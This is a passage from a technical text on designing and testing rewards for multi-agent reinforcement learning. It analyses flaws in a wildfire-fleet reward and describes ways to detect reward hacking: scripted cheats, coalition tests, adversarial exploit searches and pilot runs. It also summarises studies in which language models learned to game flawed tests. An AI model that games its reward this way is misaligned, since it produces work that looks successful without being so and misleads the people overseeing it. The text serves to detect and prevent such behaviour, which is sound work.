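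Varying the training fires within a scenario also mattered. A Pyrenees coordinator trained on fires that always started at the same point averaged 0.927 on those fires and −0.069 when the starting point varied. Training on the two scenarios one after the other worked less well than training on both at once, perhaps because the coordinator partly forgot the first.

Every policy did worse in hotter, drier and windier conditions. In Palisades, the score of the coordinator trained on both scenarios fell from 0.973 to 0.380, but its lead over the better of the two baselines grew from 0.113 to 0.232, so the tactics it had learned were still useful.

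All these comparisons use the measure that also supplied the training reward. They show that the coordinators learned to raise it, but not whether it ranks missions as the owners of a real fleet would. Çetinkaya and colleagues call the measure "notional", and their study tested coordination methods, not the formula. Working through the published formula and constants by hand reveals the following faults, none of which the study reports.

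### Loops and overlapping terms

The reward passes the shaping check because every term measures an outcome. It also gives the coordinator no way to earn reward by keeping a fire going. Burnt area, cost, emissions and deaths are running totals that never fall, and an escape can't be undone, so each step's reward is zero or negative. A coordinator that let a patch reignite to douse it again would earn nothing for the second dousing and would lose points for any new damage.

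The reward does less well on redundancy. The burnt-area term counts each hectare that burns, and the cost and emissions terms count it again in different units. Together, the three terms make up three-quarters of the weight on damage. They aren't exact duplicates, because burning towns account for most of the cost and burning vegetation for most of the emissions.

One remedy is to drop the burnt-area term unless the owners care about area for its own sake. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes a similar step. The designer lists the measurable outcomes, keeps a small set that represents the underlying objectives, and sets the weights by asking people which results they prefer.

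The formula has no term for aircraft losses, danger to crews or the water that the fleet takes from small reservoirs. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that a federal agency might own the seaplanes and a state might own the electric aircraft. Each owner would then probably want its own losses counted.

### What one death is worth

Because the formula divides deaths by the region's population, one death lowers effectiveness by $0.25/D_{\max}$. Palisades has 300,000 people in the simulation, so a death there costs 0.00000083. Burning one hectare costs $0.25/9{,}087$, or about 0.0000275, through the burnt-area term alone. One death therefore weighs as much as 0.03 hectares, or 303 square metres. The same calculation with the study's other constants gives these exchange rates:

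| One death weighs as much as | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt area | 303 m² | 9,938 m² | 6,910 m² |
| Cost of burnt area | €0.64 million | €1.75 million | €2.33 million |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 0.44 tonnes | 236 tonnes | 119 tonnes |

For Palisades, the formula gives a tonne of carbon dioxide more weight than two deaths. If one plan saves 1,000 more lives than another but lets 31 more hectares burn, at the same cost and emissions, the formula ranks it lower, which no owner would accept. Overlap between the terms makes this worse. A hectare with the region's average cost and emissions counts three times, once each through area, cost and emissions, so a death weighs only about as much as 100 square metres of such ground.

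Even a very deadly fire would barely change the published averages. In Palisades, 1,200 deaths would lower effectiveness by 0.001, or one unit in the last decimal place of the results. The real Palisades fire of January 2025 killed 12 people by the study's count, which would lower effectiveness by 0.00001.

The cause is the choice of maximum. Dividing deaths by the population gives 1 only if everyone in the region dies, so any realistic number of deaths gives a value close to zero. It also makes each death count for less in a larger town. A coordinator trained on both scenarios loses 30 times as much reward for a death in the Pyrenees, where the population is 10,000, as for a death in Palisades.

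In practice, the cost term probably protects people somewhat, because deaths and expensive damage both occur mainly in towns. This protection fails when the people at risk and the expensive property are in different places. For example, if a fire threatens a crowded district of cheap housing and an evacuated district of expensive houses, the reward is higher for saving the expensive houses.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so the terms need no separate weights. For deaths, they point to the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to price small reductions in risk. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million, far more than the price implied by any of the three scenarios.

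Even so, a realistic price per death may not be enough. At $11.6 million each, the 12 deaths in Palisades total about $139 million, while the damage exceeded $25 billion. Owners who would never trade lives for property need a priority order or a hard limit on deaths rather than a larger weight.

### Fires that leave the map

The reward subtracts 1 point for an escape, as much as for burning the entire region and killing everyone in it. This penalty has the largest effect on the results. Average effectiveness equals 1 minus the average damage minus the share of fires that escape, so the contribution of each part can be calculated from the published figures. In Palisades, the coordinator trained there beat random tactics by 0.112, of which 0.102 came from fewer escapes and 0.010 from less damage inside the region. In the Pyrenees, the coordinator trained there had an advantage of 0.139, of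 which 0.100 came from fewer escapes.

Preventing escapes is a sensible priority, but the formula omits damage beyond the boundary. The penalty is the same whether the fire is heading for empty scrub or the next town. If the coordinator can hold only one side of the region, the reward doesn't favor the side facing the town unless the choice also affects damage inside the region.

The study also counts a fire as contained if it hasn't escaped within 24 hours, even if it is still burning. A fire that crosses the boundary in the last ten minutes brings a full one-point penalty before discounting, but one that would cross ten minutes later isn't penalized. The designer could run the simulation past the limit, as in the earlier screen of stopping rules, to see how many "contained" fires later escape.

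### How discounting can favour a late escape

The discount factor creates a more serious problem. Suppose two missions both start with an effectiveness of 1. In one, the fire does 0.30 damage in the first step, and the fleet then contains it. In the other, the fire does only 0.02 damage in the first step but escapes at step 140, more than 23 hours into the mission.

| | Contained after heavy damage | Escapes late |
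|---|---|---|
| Final effectiveness | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Return without discounting | −0.30 | −1.02 |
| Return with a discount factor of 0.99 | −0.30 | −0.27 |

The first reward has full weight, but a reward at step 140 has a weight of $0.99^{139}$, or about 0.25. The late escape therefore returns $-0.02 - 0.25 = -0.27$, a higher return than the contained fire, even though it ends with far lower effectiveness. With these damage figures, any escape in the last 17 steps returns more than the contained fire.

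This example is constructed. Çetinkaya and colleagues did not observe a coordinator accepting a late escape to avoid early damage, and their coordinators let fewer fires escape than random tactics did. The example shows that the training reward can rank missions differently from the measure it comes from, but not how often the fleet would face such a choice. Damage of 0.30 in ten minutes is unrealistic, though spreading it over the first hour would barely change the result.

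Discounting also weakens the penalty for more ordinary escapes. *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) describes an earlier version of the study with two aircraft and a 16-hour limit, which matched the average time a fire took to reach the edge of the Palisades region. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for an escape after 16 hours is multiplied by about 0.38.

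If the earlier version, with its shorter time limit, also used 0.99, the latest possible escape would have returned about −0.40 with the same early damage of 0.02. That is worse than −0.30, as it should be. Extending the limit to 24 hours reverses the order, even though the effectiveness formula stays the same.

A common rule of thumb, which Knox recommends, is to calculate how long a reward takes to lose 90% of its value, but this would not reveal the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes 229 steps, which is 23 seconds for a car that acts ten times a second and 38 hours for the firefighting fleet. The discount factor looks safe for the fleet because 38 hours is longer than any episode. Knox and colleagues' original procedure would not reveal the problem either, because it leaves out discounting, and without discounting the two missions are in the right order. The designer has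 to calculate returns with the discount factor that training will use.

Knox distinguishes two discount factors that people often confuse. One is part of the problem statement and determines which policies are better. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, which researchers often lower to make training more stable. For tasks that end, Knox recommends no discounting in the problem statement. The firefighting study follows this recommendation in its evaluation, which uses final effectiveness, but its coordinators learned from discounted rewards.

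The simplest fix is to train with a discount factor of 1. The rewards then add up to final effectiveness minus starting effectiveness, which is exactly what the study evaluates. If training becomes unstable, an alternative is a factor of 0.999, which also puts the two missions in the right order and gives the late escape a return of about −0.89.

Removing the discount exposes another fault, however. An escape ends the episode, so the fleet loses no points for anything that burns afterwards. Suppose the fleet can delay a fire's escape but not prevent it. If the fire escapes at step 50 after damage of 0.05, the undiscounted return is −1.05. If the fleet holds it until step 100 and the damage inside the region reaches 0.25, the return is −1.25. The fleet therefore scores higher by letting the fire escape early, even though the delay would give people outside the region eight more hours to leave.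 To remove this incentive, the designer could simulate a larger area and keep counting damage after the fire crosses the boundary.

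## Testing candidate rewards in the simulator before training

A designer can work out by hand the total reward for a few imagined missions, but not for ten aircraft reacting to a spreading fire. A simulator can calculate this, and most of the useful tests need no training. It makes sense to start with the test that needs the least computation, replaying single steps, and end with the one that needs the most, training a small agent to exploit flaws in the reward function.

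### Replaying recorded states with other actions

The designer saves states during ordinary episodes and then restores each one. One agent takes a different action while the others repeat their original actions, and the simulator runs for one step. For the firefighting fleet, trying all 17 tactics for each of the ten aircraft in 1,000 saved states takes 170,000 steps. That is about 1,200 full-length episodes, less than 1% of the 150,000 episodes that each coordinator trained on.

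The number to look at is the signed gap between acting and staying put:

$$\Delta_i(s,a_i) = R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}) - R_i(s,\text{stay},a_{-i})$$

Here $s$ is the saved state, $a_i$ is the action under test and $a_{-i}$ is the other agents' recorded actions. The gap should be negative for an action that harms the mission and positive for one that helps. A gap of zero on a harmful action means the reward does not discourage it.

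In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) used gaps like this to repair rewards. For each task, they fixed in advance measurements of which actions a candidate reward favours and how it divides credit among the agents. A language model then used the measurements to rewrite the reward's code. Two of the three tasks came from Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two chefs cook and deliver soup. In the Forced Coordination layout, only one chef can supply ingredients, so the chefs have to cooperate.

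Overcooked's standard intermediate reward gave a chef 5 points for picking up any cooked soup, even one that broke the recipe. The gap for picking up an invalid soup was therefore +5, and the gap for starting to cook one was zero. Agents that trained on this reward exploited the bonus. In 150 test episodes they delivered 407 soups, all of them invalid, and 386 contained a single onion. The language model's repairs went like this, with one training run for each reward:

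| Reward | Gap for invalid cooking | Gap for invalid pickup | Return from the task | Invalid soups per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Round 1: penalise both invalid events | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Round 1: add shared credit for placing ingredients | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Round 2: correct the pickup gap | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 | 0.07 |
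| Round 2: also credit the supplier for valid soups | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 | 0.27 |

The penalties in the second row gave both gaps the right sign, and the chefs stopped making bad soup, but they didn't make any good soup either. They cooperated only when both received credit for placing ingredients, even though the pickup gap was still slightly positive. Giving the gaps the right sign can therefore remove a bad incentive without creating a useful one.

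A single-step replay also misses problems that take several steps to appear. The delivery drone's waypoint loop would pass, because a point for entering a waypoint looks reasonable and there is no penalty for leaving. Longer replays help but soon need a lot of computation, since three steps of one aircraft's tactics give 4,913 sequences from each saved state. If the saved states all come from competent missions, the test won't cover the odd situations that a learning agent will get into, so some recordings should come from random or deliberately bad behaviour.

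### Who receives the credit

Urgun and Gungor also isolated the effect of sharing intermediate rewards between the chefs in Overcooked. The game's standard reward gives points only to the chef who performs the rewarded action. Their hand-written reward had the same terms but shared the points between the chefs. In the Forced Coordination layout, training with the shared reward led to an average return of 65.6, compared with 0.4 for the standard reward.

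They then ran the same test on the reward the language model had repaired. When the cook placed an ingredient, that reward gave the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5. Giving all 6 points to the cook left the team's total unchanged, but the return fell from about 68 to 0.4. Useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, because the supplier no longer earned anything from them and stopped providing ingredients. The return fell in all five training runs, so this is the study's most convincing result.

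A designer who looks only at the team's total reward would see no difference between the two versions. Designers can easily make the same mistake in a system of systems, for example by rewarding the aircraft that drops the water but not the drone that found the fire. In the kitchen, a difference reward based on delivered soups would avoid this mistake, since neither chef can deliver a soup alone. How the reward is divided matters only if each agent learns from its own reward. An algorithm that adds all the rewards together treats the two versions the same, but agents with separate owners will rarely train that way.

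Credit measurements can also show when agents are working towards different goals. In the third task, Level-Based Foraging, agents must work together to collect some of the food. A hand-written reward gave an agent 0.056 points on average for approaching its own nearest food when this took the team away from a shared target. The repaired reward deducted 0.010 points for the same moves and raised the credit for progress towards the shared target from 0.031 to 0.086.

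### Whether language models can replace hand-made rewards

Su, Sun and Yu argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) that writing rewards by hand for multi-agent systems is "approaching obsolescence". Instead, people would describe the goal in ordinary language, and a language model would write the reward and revise it based on how the agents behaved. Their main evidence is Eureka, a method in which GPT-4 wrote reward code for 29 simulated robot tasks and revised it after training. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. A description such as "minimise collisions" also applies to two agents or twenty, whereas an engineer may have to retune numerical weights when the number changes.

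Eureka's tasks had a single agent, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for tasks with several agents. They propose five experiments to gather such evidence but report no results. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to teams, using a language model to generate dense rewards for each agent from a description of the task and the team's goal.

Urgun and Gungor provide a more useful test, because they compared five conditions with the same learning algorithm. The first used only the task reward and the second added hand-written intermediate rewards. In the third, a language model followed Eureka's pattern of revising rewards from training statistics. The last two used a language-model agent, with and without the incentive measurements. Each language-model condition could spend the equivalent of six full training runs on its search. These are the average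 returns of five new training runs with each final reward:

| Condition | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages (second kitchen) | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Hand-written | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Eureka pattern | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Agent without measurements | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Agent with measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

In the second kitchen, every language-model reward did much better than the hand-written one, and the measurements made little difference. In Forced Coordination, the reward from the agent without measurements did worse than the hand-written one, but that agent started from the flawed standard reward, while the Eureka pattern started from the hand-written one. The agents with and without measurements can be compared fairly because they had the same model, tools, budget and starting point.

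The measurements probably helped in Forced Coordination, but by how much is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the gain over the agent without them runs from 5.9 to 93.9 points, and the interval for the gain over the hand-written reward includes zero. When the researchers doubled the training, the Eureka pattern nearly caught up, at 163.1 against 168.0. They ran each search only once, and every search used two agents in the kitchen tasks and the same language model.

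These results fit Su and colleagues' near-term forecast, in which language models draft rewards and engineers refine them, better than the claim that reward engineering is ending. The language model wrote the code, but people had decided which events to measure in each task. A stronger model might also write the measurements, which Urgun and Gungor suggest as future work, but the owners would still have to decide what counts as harm. Su and colleagues point out that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping, and different owners may well mean different things by it.

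### Scoring good, idle and cheating scripts

Scripts for whole episodes catch delayed effects that a single-step replay misses. The screen of the domain already produced scripts that cheat. The designer now adds some that do the job well, some that do it badly and some that do nothing, and checks that the reward ranks them correctly. *StoreBench*, the simulated online clothes shop, used six scripts, which earned these average scores:

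| Script | Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smart-triage | Runs the shop by sensible rules of thumb | 0.764 |
| Rule-based | Works through a checklist | 0.638 |
| Blast-list | Ships everything and decides nothing | 0.463 |
| Absentee | Attends every session but never acts | 0.100 |
| Exploiter | Repeats every exploit that the developers found and closed | 0.039 |
| Do-nothing | Does nothing at all | 0.000 |

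The developers required the scripts to score in the right order, and the better of the two thoughtful scripts to beat the one that ships everything by a minimum gap. Without that gap, the task would reward effort over judgement. The pass mark had to differ from the neighbouring scripts' scores by more than the random variation between runs, and the exploiter had to score below the scripts that traded honestly. The developers checked these conditions separately for every combination of task and random seed.

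The absentee's score of 0.100 comes entirely from attendance, which the formula weights at 0.1, compared with 0.7 for business growth and 0.2 for reliability. Zarov and colleagues learned from repairing their own training tasks that constant, empty and do-nothing policies should score about zero. A floor of 0.1 is probably harmless here because honest trading scores over four times as much, but a larger attendance weight could teach agents to turn up and do nothing. If a reward consists entirely of penalties, an idle script can't be expected to score zero, and only its rank matters.

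If the owners disagree about weights, the designer can log each part of the reward separately and recompute the ranking with each owner's weights, without rerunning the simulator. *StoreBench* found its ranking stable under alternative weightings. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends this idea by training policies against a whole set of plausible rewards instead of one.

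Scripts test only the behaviour their writers thought of. *StoreBench*'s developers found their exploits by auditing 756 agent trials as well as by searching the code, and Zarov and colleagues first noticed many loopholes from agents' behaviour rather than in code review. A correct ranking also doesn't show that agents can learn from the reward. Overcooked's task reward would rank a chef who delivers valid soup above an idle one, yet agents trained on it alone received no reward.

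### Solving a small version of the domain exactly

In a small enough domain, the designer can calculate the best policy instead of guessing at it. Dynamic programming does this by repeatedly updating the value of each state until the values stop changing:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

Suppose a reduced fire simulator has one aircraft and one patch of ground. A load of water on the burning patch earns 1 point and leaves it damp. A second load puts the fire out for good, earns 5 points and ends the episode. If the aircraft waits instead, the damp patch has a 50% chance of reigniting at each step. From the damp state, the value of always waiting for the fire to return is

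$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(2+\gamma)}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, this is about 3.1, so the aircraft does better by putting the fire out. With 0.99, it is about 33, and the best policy is to keep the fire going forever. The best policy changes at a discount factor of about 0.936. A designer who ran a scripted cheat only at 0.9 would have approved this reward.

For a somewhat larger domain, the designer solves for the optimal policy under the training reward and the optimal policy under the held-out metric, then scores both on the metric. The difference between the scores is how much performance on the metric would be lost if training worked perfectly. If several policies tie for the highest reward, the designer should use the one that scores worst on the metric for this comparison, since training could choose any of them.

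The number of states limits the size of problem this can handle. A three-by-three grid in which each cell is unburnt, burning or burnt has 19,683 possible states. Adding two aircraft that can each be over any cell raises the total to about 1.6 million, which an ordinary computer can handle. A ten-by-ten grid has about $5 \times 10^{47}$ states, even without aircraft.

A reduced domain can't show problems that depend on what the designer removed. For example, a model with one fleet can't show that five fleets together empty the reservoir. The exact solution also shows what a perfect learner would do, and real algorithms can do much worse, as most of the agents with a per-machine penalty did in cyber defence. When the agents have separate rewards, there may be no single best policy to calculate, so the designer has to check whether any agent would gain by deviating from the intended policy.

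### Testing whether one agent or a coalition gains by deviating

Suppose three firefighting fleets, A, B and C, earn 10 points for each drop that at least one other fleet confirms. Flying to the fire costs 4 points in fuel. A fleet can cheat by claiming a drop without flying and by confirming every claim it receives. Honest fleets confirm only real drops. One round then gives these rewards:

| Fleets that cheat | A's reward | B's reward | C's reward | Hectares saved |
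|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If A cheats alone, the others refuse its claim, and its reward falls from 6 to 0. The same applies to B and C, so honest behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. It therefore passes a test that changes one fleet's behaviour at a time. If A and B cheat together, each confirms the other's false claim and gains 4 points. C then also gains 4 by joining them, and the fire burns unchecked. Once all three cheat, a fleet that returns to honest work drops from 10 points to 6, so cheating by all three is also a Nash equilibrium.

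The designer can use the same table to test a rule change. Suppose satellites check a random share $q$ of the claims, and a fleet caught making a false claim loses 30 points instead of earning 10. Each fleet in a cheating pair then has an expected reward of $10 - 40q$, which is below the honest reward of 6 when $q$ is more than 0.1. Checking slightly more than one claim in ten therefore removes the incentive to cheat as a pair, as long as fleets can't predict which claims the satellites will check.

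In a full simulator, scripts replace the table's two choices. Every agent starts with the intended script, and the designer switches one agent or a group to alternatives and compares their returns. With ten agents and five alternatives for each, there are 50 possible deviations by single agents, 1,125 by pairs and 15,000 by groups of three. Random events make the returns vary, so each combination needs several episodes. To limit the number of episodes, the designer can test all the single deviations and then only those groups whose members share a resource or report on one another.

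If owners can compensate each other, both may have a reason to cheat even when only one gains directly. In the example, B could stay honest about its own drops but confirm A's false claim. A would gain 4 points and B would gain nothing, but A could give B 2 of those points and leave both better off. Where such transfers are possible, the designer should check the group's total reward as well as each member's.

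The test depends on knowing what each owner's agent is trying to maximise, which the designer of a collaborative system may have to guess. It also covers only the scripts in the library. Training one agent against fixed scripts for the others will find stronger deviations, but this requires a training run.

### Training an agent to find exploits

The most expensive test before a pilot run is to train an agent whose goal is to earn a high reward while doing badly on the mission. With the training reward $R$ and the held-out metric $M$ both scaled from 0 to 1, a simple objective is

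$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[M].$$

The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 0.7 with a mission score of 0.1, while sabotage earns a reward of 0.1 with a mission score of 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the search objective is 0.6 for the exploit and 0.1 for sabotage, so the search favours the exploit. With $\lambda = 10$, the objective is −0.3 for the exploit and 0.1 for sabotage, so the search returns sabotage, which isn't a loophole because the reward already discourages it. Setting a hard minimum on reward instead avoids this problem. The agent then minimises the mission score while earning at least as much reward as a competent script.

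The nearest published method comes from research on language models. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a "Hacker" to earn high scores from a learned reward model while avoiding detection by an auditor. A penalty for straying too far from the original language model stops the Hacker from producing nonsense that scores well. A fleet designer could similarly penalise actions that no real operator would take.

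*Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Design of Complex Systems* (Grimstad and Morozov, 2023) proposes a similar method for finding faults, a game in which a red agent causes faults in a computer system and a green agent repairs them. The game penalises the red agent more for unlikely faults, which pushes it towards combinations of plausible faults that engineers might overlook. The proposal has no experimental results. Grimstad and Morozov warn that the game may leave out part of the real system's behaviour, and that it may suit malicious attacks better than random failures.

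Most of the evidence that automated searches find real flaws comes from software tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites one search that found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks for AI agents. Its own audit confirms exploits by running them, whereas earlier audits relied on the judgment of language models or people. A fleet designer should do the same by replaying each suspected exploit with new random seeds and checking both the reward and the mission score.

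A search that finds no problems is weak evidence that the reward is safe, because a small search agent may miss problems that a full training run will find. The search uses the held-out metric, so it must not use the scenarios reserved for the final decision.

### Stress tests for suspicious scores

An unusual strategy with a high score may be an exploit or a legitimate solution. In an *evaluator stress test*, the designer tries to tell which by changing something that shouldn't affect how well the agent did, such as a camera angle or the order of entries in a log, and scoring the same behaviour again. If the score falls sharply, it probably depended on a quirk of the evaluator. The designer has to be sure that the change is irrelevant, because legitimate behaviour can also score worse if the change makes the task harder. The test also misses exploits that survive every change the designer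 tries, such as those that arise because the reward specifies the wrong outcome.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) developed a detection method on 15 simulated domains, including Atari games and walking robots. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes as hacking or not. The current version of the paper presents the method as an evaluator stress test and reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for reinforcement learning, meaning that about 22% of its flags were false alarms and it missed about 18% of the hacking.

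However, the 2025 version gave exactly the same two figures for six detectors, none of which worked by changing something and rescoring the behaviour. One compared the training reward with a known true objective, another checked for a falling correlation between the two, and others checked for unusual actions or impossible scores. The figures are therefore poor evidence that stress tests in particular work. Detectors that need a known true objective are also of limited use to a designer whose held-out metric may be wrong.

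False alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags in a domain that the designer has already screened. Suppose that 20% of the labelled episodes were hacking. The method would then have flagged about 5.6% of the honest ones. If only 2% of episodes in a new domain are hacking and the method's error rates stay the same, fewer than one flag in four will be correct. A person who knows the mission should therefore watch the flagged episodes before anyone changes the reward.

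## Using pilot runs to see and predict reward hacking

A pilot run is a small training run with the learning algorithm, reward and domain that the designer intends to use at full scale. The agents search for reward themselves, so a pilot can reveal loopholes that nobody thought to script. It can also miss loopholes that increase reward only for larger agents or agents that train for longer.

### Running a pilot

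For the firefighting fleet, a pilot might train a coordinator for 5,000 episodes instead of 150,000. At regular intervals, the designer saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and tests it with learning turned off. The tests all use the same set of fires, which is separate from the fires reserved for the final decision. For each test, the designer records the total training reward, every term in it and the held-out metric.

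One pilot run isn't enough, because the random seed, which sets the initial network and the chance events in training, can determine whether an agent ever finds a loophole. If a reward leads to hacking in one run out of five, three pilot runs will all miss it about half the time, and ten runs will all miss it about 11% of the time. Even ten runs without hacking are compatible with a hacking rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Plotting each seed separately is best, since averaging ten runs can hide a single bad run.

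Averages over episodes can hide a loophole too. Suppose the aircraft in the earlier wildfire example keeps the fire going in 2% of episodes and otherwise puts it out quickly. Its average reward rises only from 12 to 13 and the average burned area from 40 to 45 hectares, which looks unremarkable. Someone who knows the mission should therefore watch the highest-scoring episodes at each checkpoint, any that rank high on reward but low on the held-out metric, and a few random ones to see normal behaviour.

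The designer should also vary how capable the agents are. Testing two network sizes with five seeds each takes only ten runs, because checkpoints from those runs already show the effect of training length. If the larger network earns more reward but does worse on the held-out metric, a full-scale agent will probably do even worse on that metric.

### Reading the two curves

The basic plot shows training reward and the held-out metric against training steps. If both rise, the reward is working so far, but this is weak evidence about what will happen later. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how high reward correlates with real quality early in training. The correlation breaks down when strong optimisation pushes a model towards unusual outputs that the evaluator can't judge well.

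*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "hacking threshold" as the point beyond which more optimisation lowers the true reward. It studies methods that use a reward to choose among a trained model's outputs. It proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward can change direction at most once as the selection gets stronger, so a decline after a peak would not reverse. The proof doesn't cover several agents learning at once, where a dip may be temporary because the agents are still adapting to one another.

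True performance does not always peak under a flawed reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a reward that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every output correctly, so using it to select the best output does no harm. With other flawed rewards, true performance may decline from the start, or decline and then recover. Plotting the scores of an untrained policy and a competent script on the same chart makes an immediate decline easier to recognise.

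### Capable agents and sudden onset

A pilot with small agents can make a flawed reward look safe. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated domains. They varied the size of the agent's network, the training time, how finely the agent could control its actions and how accurately it could observe its surroundings. More capable agents often earned more training reward and less true reward. Five of the nine rewards led to hacking. In four cases, true performance fell suddenly once the agents passed some level of capability.

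In one of their domains, a learning agent controlled a car joining a motorway from a side road. The training reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the true goal was a short average journey time. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car before it merged, because merging slowed the cars already on the motorway, which outnumbered those joining.

An example with invented numbers shows why stopping can increase the reward. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join, and each has to travel 3 kilometres. If the tenth car merges, all ten average 25 metres per second and take 120 seconds. If it stops, the other nine average 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds, but the tenth is still waiting when the episode ends after ten minutes. Stopping raises the average speed from 25 to 27 metres per second, but it raises the average journey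 time from 120 seconds to at least 150.

Hacking occurred even where the training reward and the true reward were positively correlated, so a positive correlation in a pilot isn't enough reason to approve a reward. Pan and colleagues also proposed detecting sudden changes in behaviour by comparing a new policy with a trusted one. For a fleet, the trusted policy could be that of a small pilot agent that operators have watched closely.

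Language models have since shown a similar decline during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs, using a flawed set of tests as the reward and a complete set as the held-out metric. In their main experiment, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least a quarter of attempts in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. A pilot run that stopped at step 100 would have ended near the peak and missed the decline.

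Beigi and colleagues also looked for an earlier warning. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it and why. The warning score was the share of solutions for which the model's answers showed a clear grasp of all three points. It passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

The score gave information about later hacking that the current hacking rate didn't. Checkpoints with a high score that were hacking less than 5% of the time reached 37% on average within 20 steps. Checkpoints that were already hacking 15–30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%.

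These results come from coding tasks with exploits the researchers knew about, and a fleet's control network can't answer questions. A designer could instead track the agent's value estimates for states that lead to a known exploit, but the study doesn't test this.

The study's results are also a reason not to start the full run from a pilot policy that has hacked. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the correct reward, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%. When they restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 for a fresh model.

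### Telling hacking apart from poor coordination

Agents that have failed to learn or coordinate will also score poorly on the held-out metric. The designer can tell these failures from hacking by running a reference policy, such as a competent script or a central planner, and comparing it with the learned policy on both the reward and the held-out metric.

| Learned policy compared with the reference | Likely explanation |
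|---|---|
| More training reward, worse on the held-out metric | Reward hacking |
| Less training reward, worse on the held-out metric | Poor learning or coordination |
| More training reward, better on the held-out metric | A better policy than the reference |
| Less training reward, better on the held-out metric | A flaw in the reward that training hasn't yet exploited |

If the agents have separate rewards, the designer has to make the comparison for each agent. When some agents gain and others lose, the cause may be a conflict between owners rather than a loophole.

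In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) measured coordination losses in simulated maintenance. Four agents each looked after one component, which could be undamaged, badly damaged or failed. At each step, an agent could inspect its component, repair it or do nothing. The agents shared one cost, which combined the costs of inspections and repairs, a fixed charge for sending out crews and the expected cost of system failure.

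The researchers varied redundancy by changing how many of the four components had to work for the system to keep running. The system was small enough for a central planner to find a nearly optimal policy, which served as the reference. They tested nine learning algorithms, seven of which had each agent choose its own action. They ran each algorithm with ten seeds and tested 11 checkpoints per run on 100,000 simulated episodes each. The table compares the planner with the best result from each of those seven algorithms and the best of many fixed maintenance rules. The percentages for the fixed rule and the two middle figures for separate agents were calculated from the published costs.

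| Components that must work | Planner's cost | Extra cost, best fixed rule | Extra cost, separate agents (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 747.5 | 22% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 4 | 303.9 | 18% | 2.2% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.6 | 15% | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 50.4 | 39% | 10.3% |

With no redundancy, every component needs maintenance, so each agent can look after its own. With more redundancy, the agents have to agree on which components to maintain and when. The agents' losses grew as a result, but they still did much better than the fixed rule. One algorithm gave every agent full information about every component, but its loss still rose from about 0.3% to 6.8%, so sharing information didn't solve the problem.

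None of this was reward hacking, because the agents trained on the same cost that the researchers used to judge them, and the planner did better on it. The pattern also persisted in smaller systems when the researchers halved the penalty for failure, so adjusting the reward would probably not have helped.

Bhustali and colleagues explain part of the loss with a game for two agents whose components have both failed. In this example, each repair costs 10 and a system failure costs 100. If the system needs only one working component, the best plan is to repair just one. Some algorithms give each agent's action its own value and add the values. Averaged over the other agent's two choices, repairing costs 15 and doing nothing costs 55, so both agents repair, at a total cost of 20 instead of 10. If the system needs both components, the averages are 65 and 105, so both agents again repair, which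 is now the best plan.

Strange-looking behaviour can also be correct. When the system needed only one working component, most of the separately controlled teams let the two components with the most expensive repairs deteriorate towards failure. The central planner did the same, which suggests that this was not neglect. In a system of systems, the owners of those components might still object, but they would be disagreeing with the objective, not identifying a fault in training.

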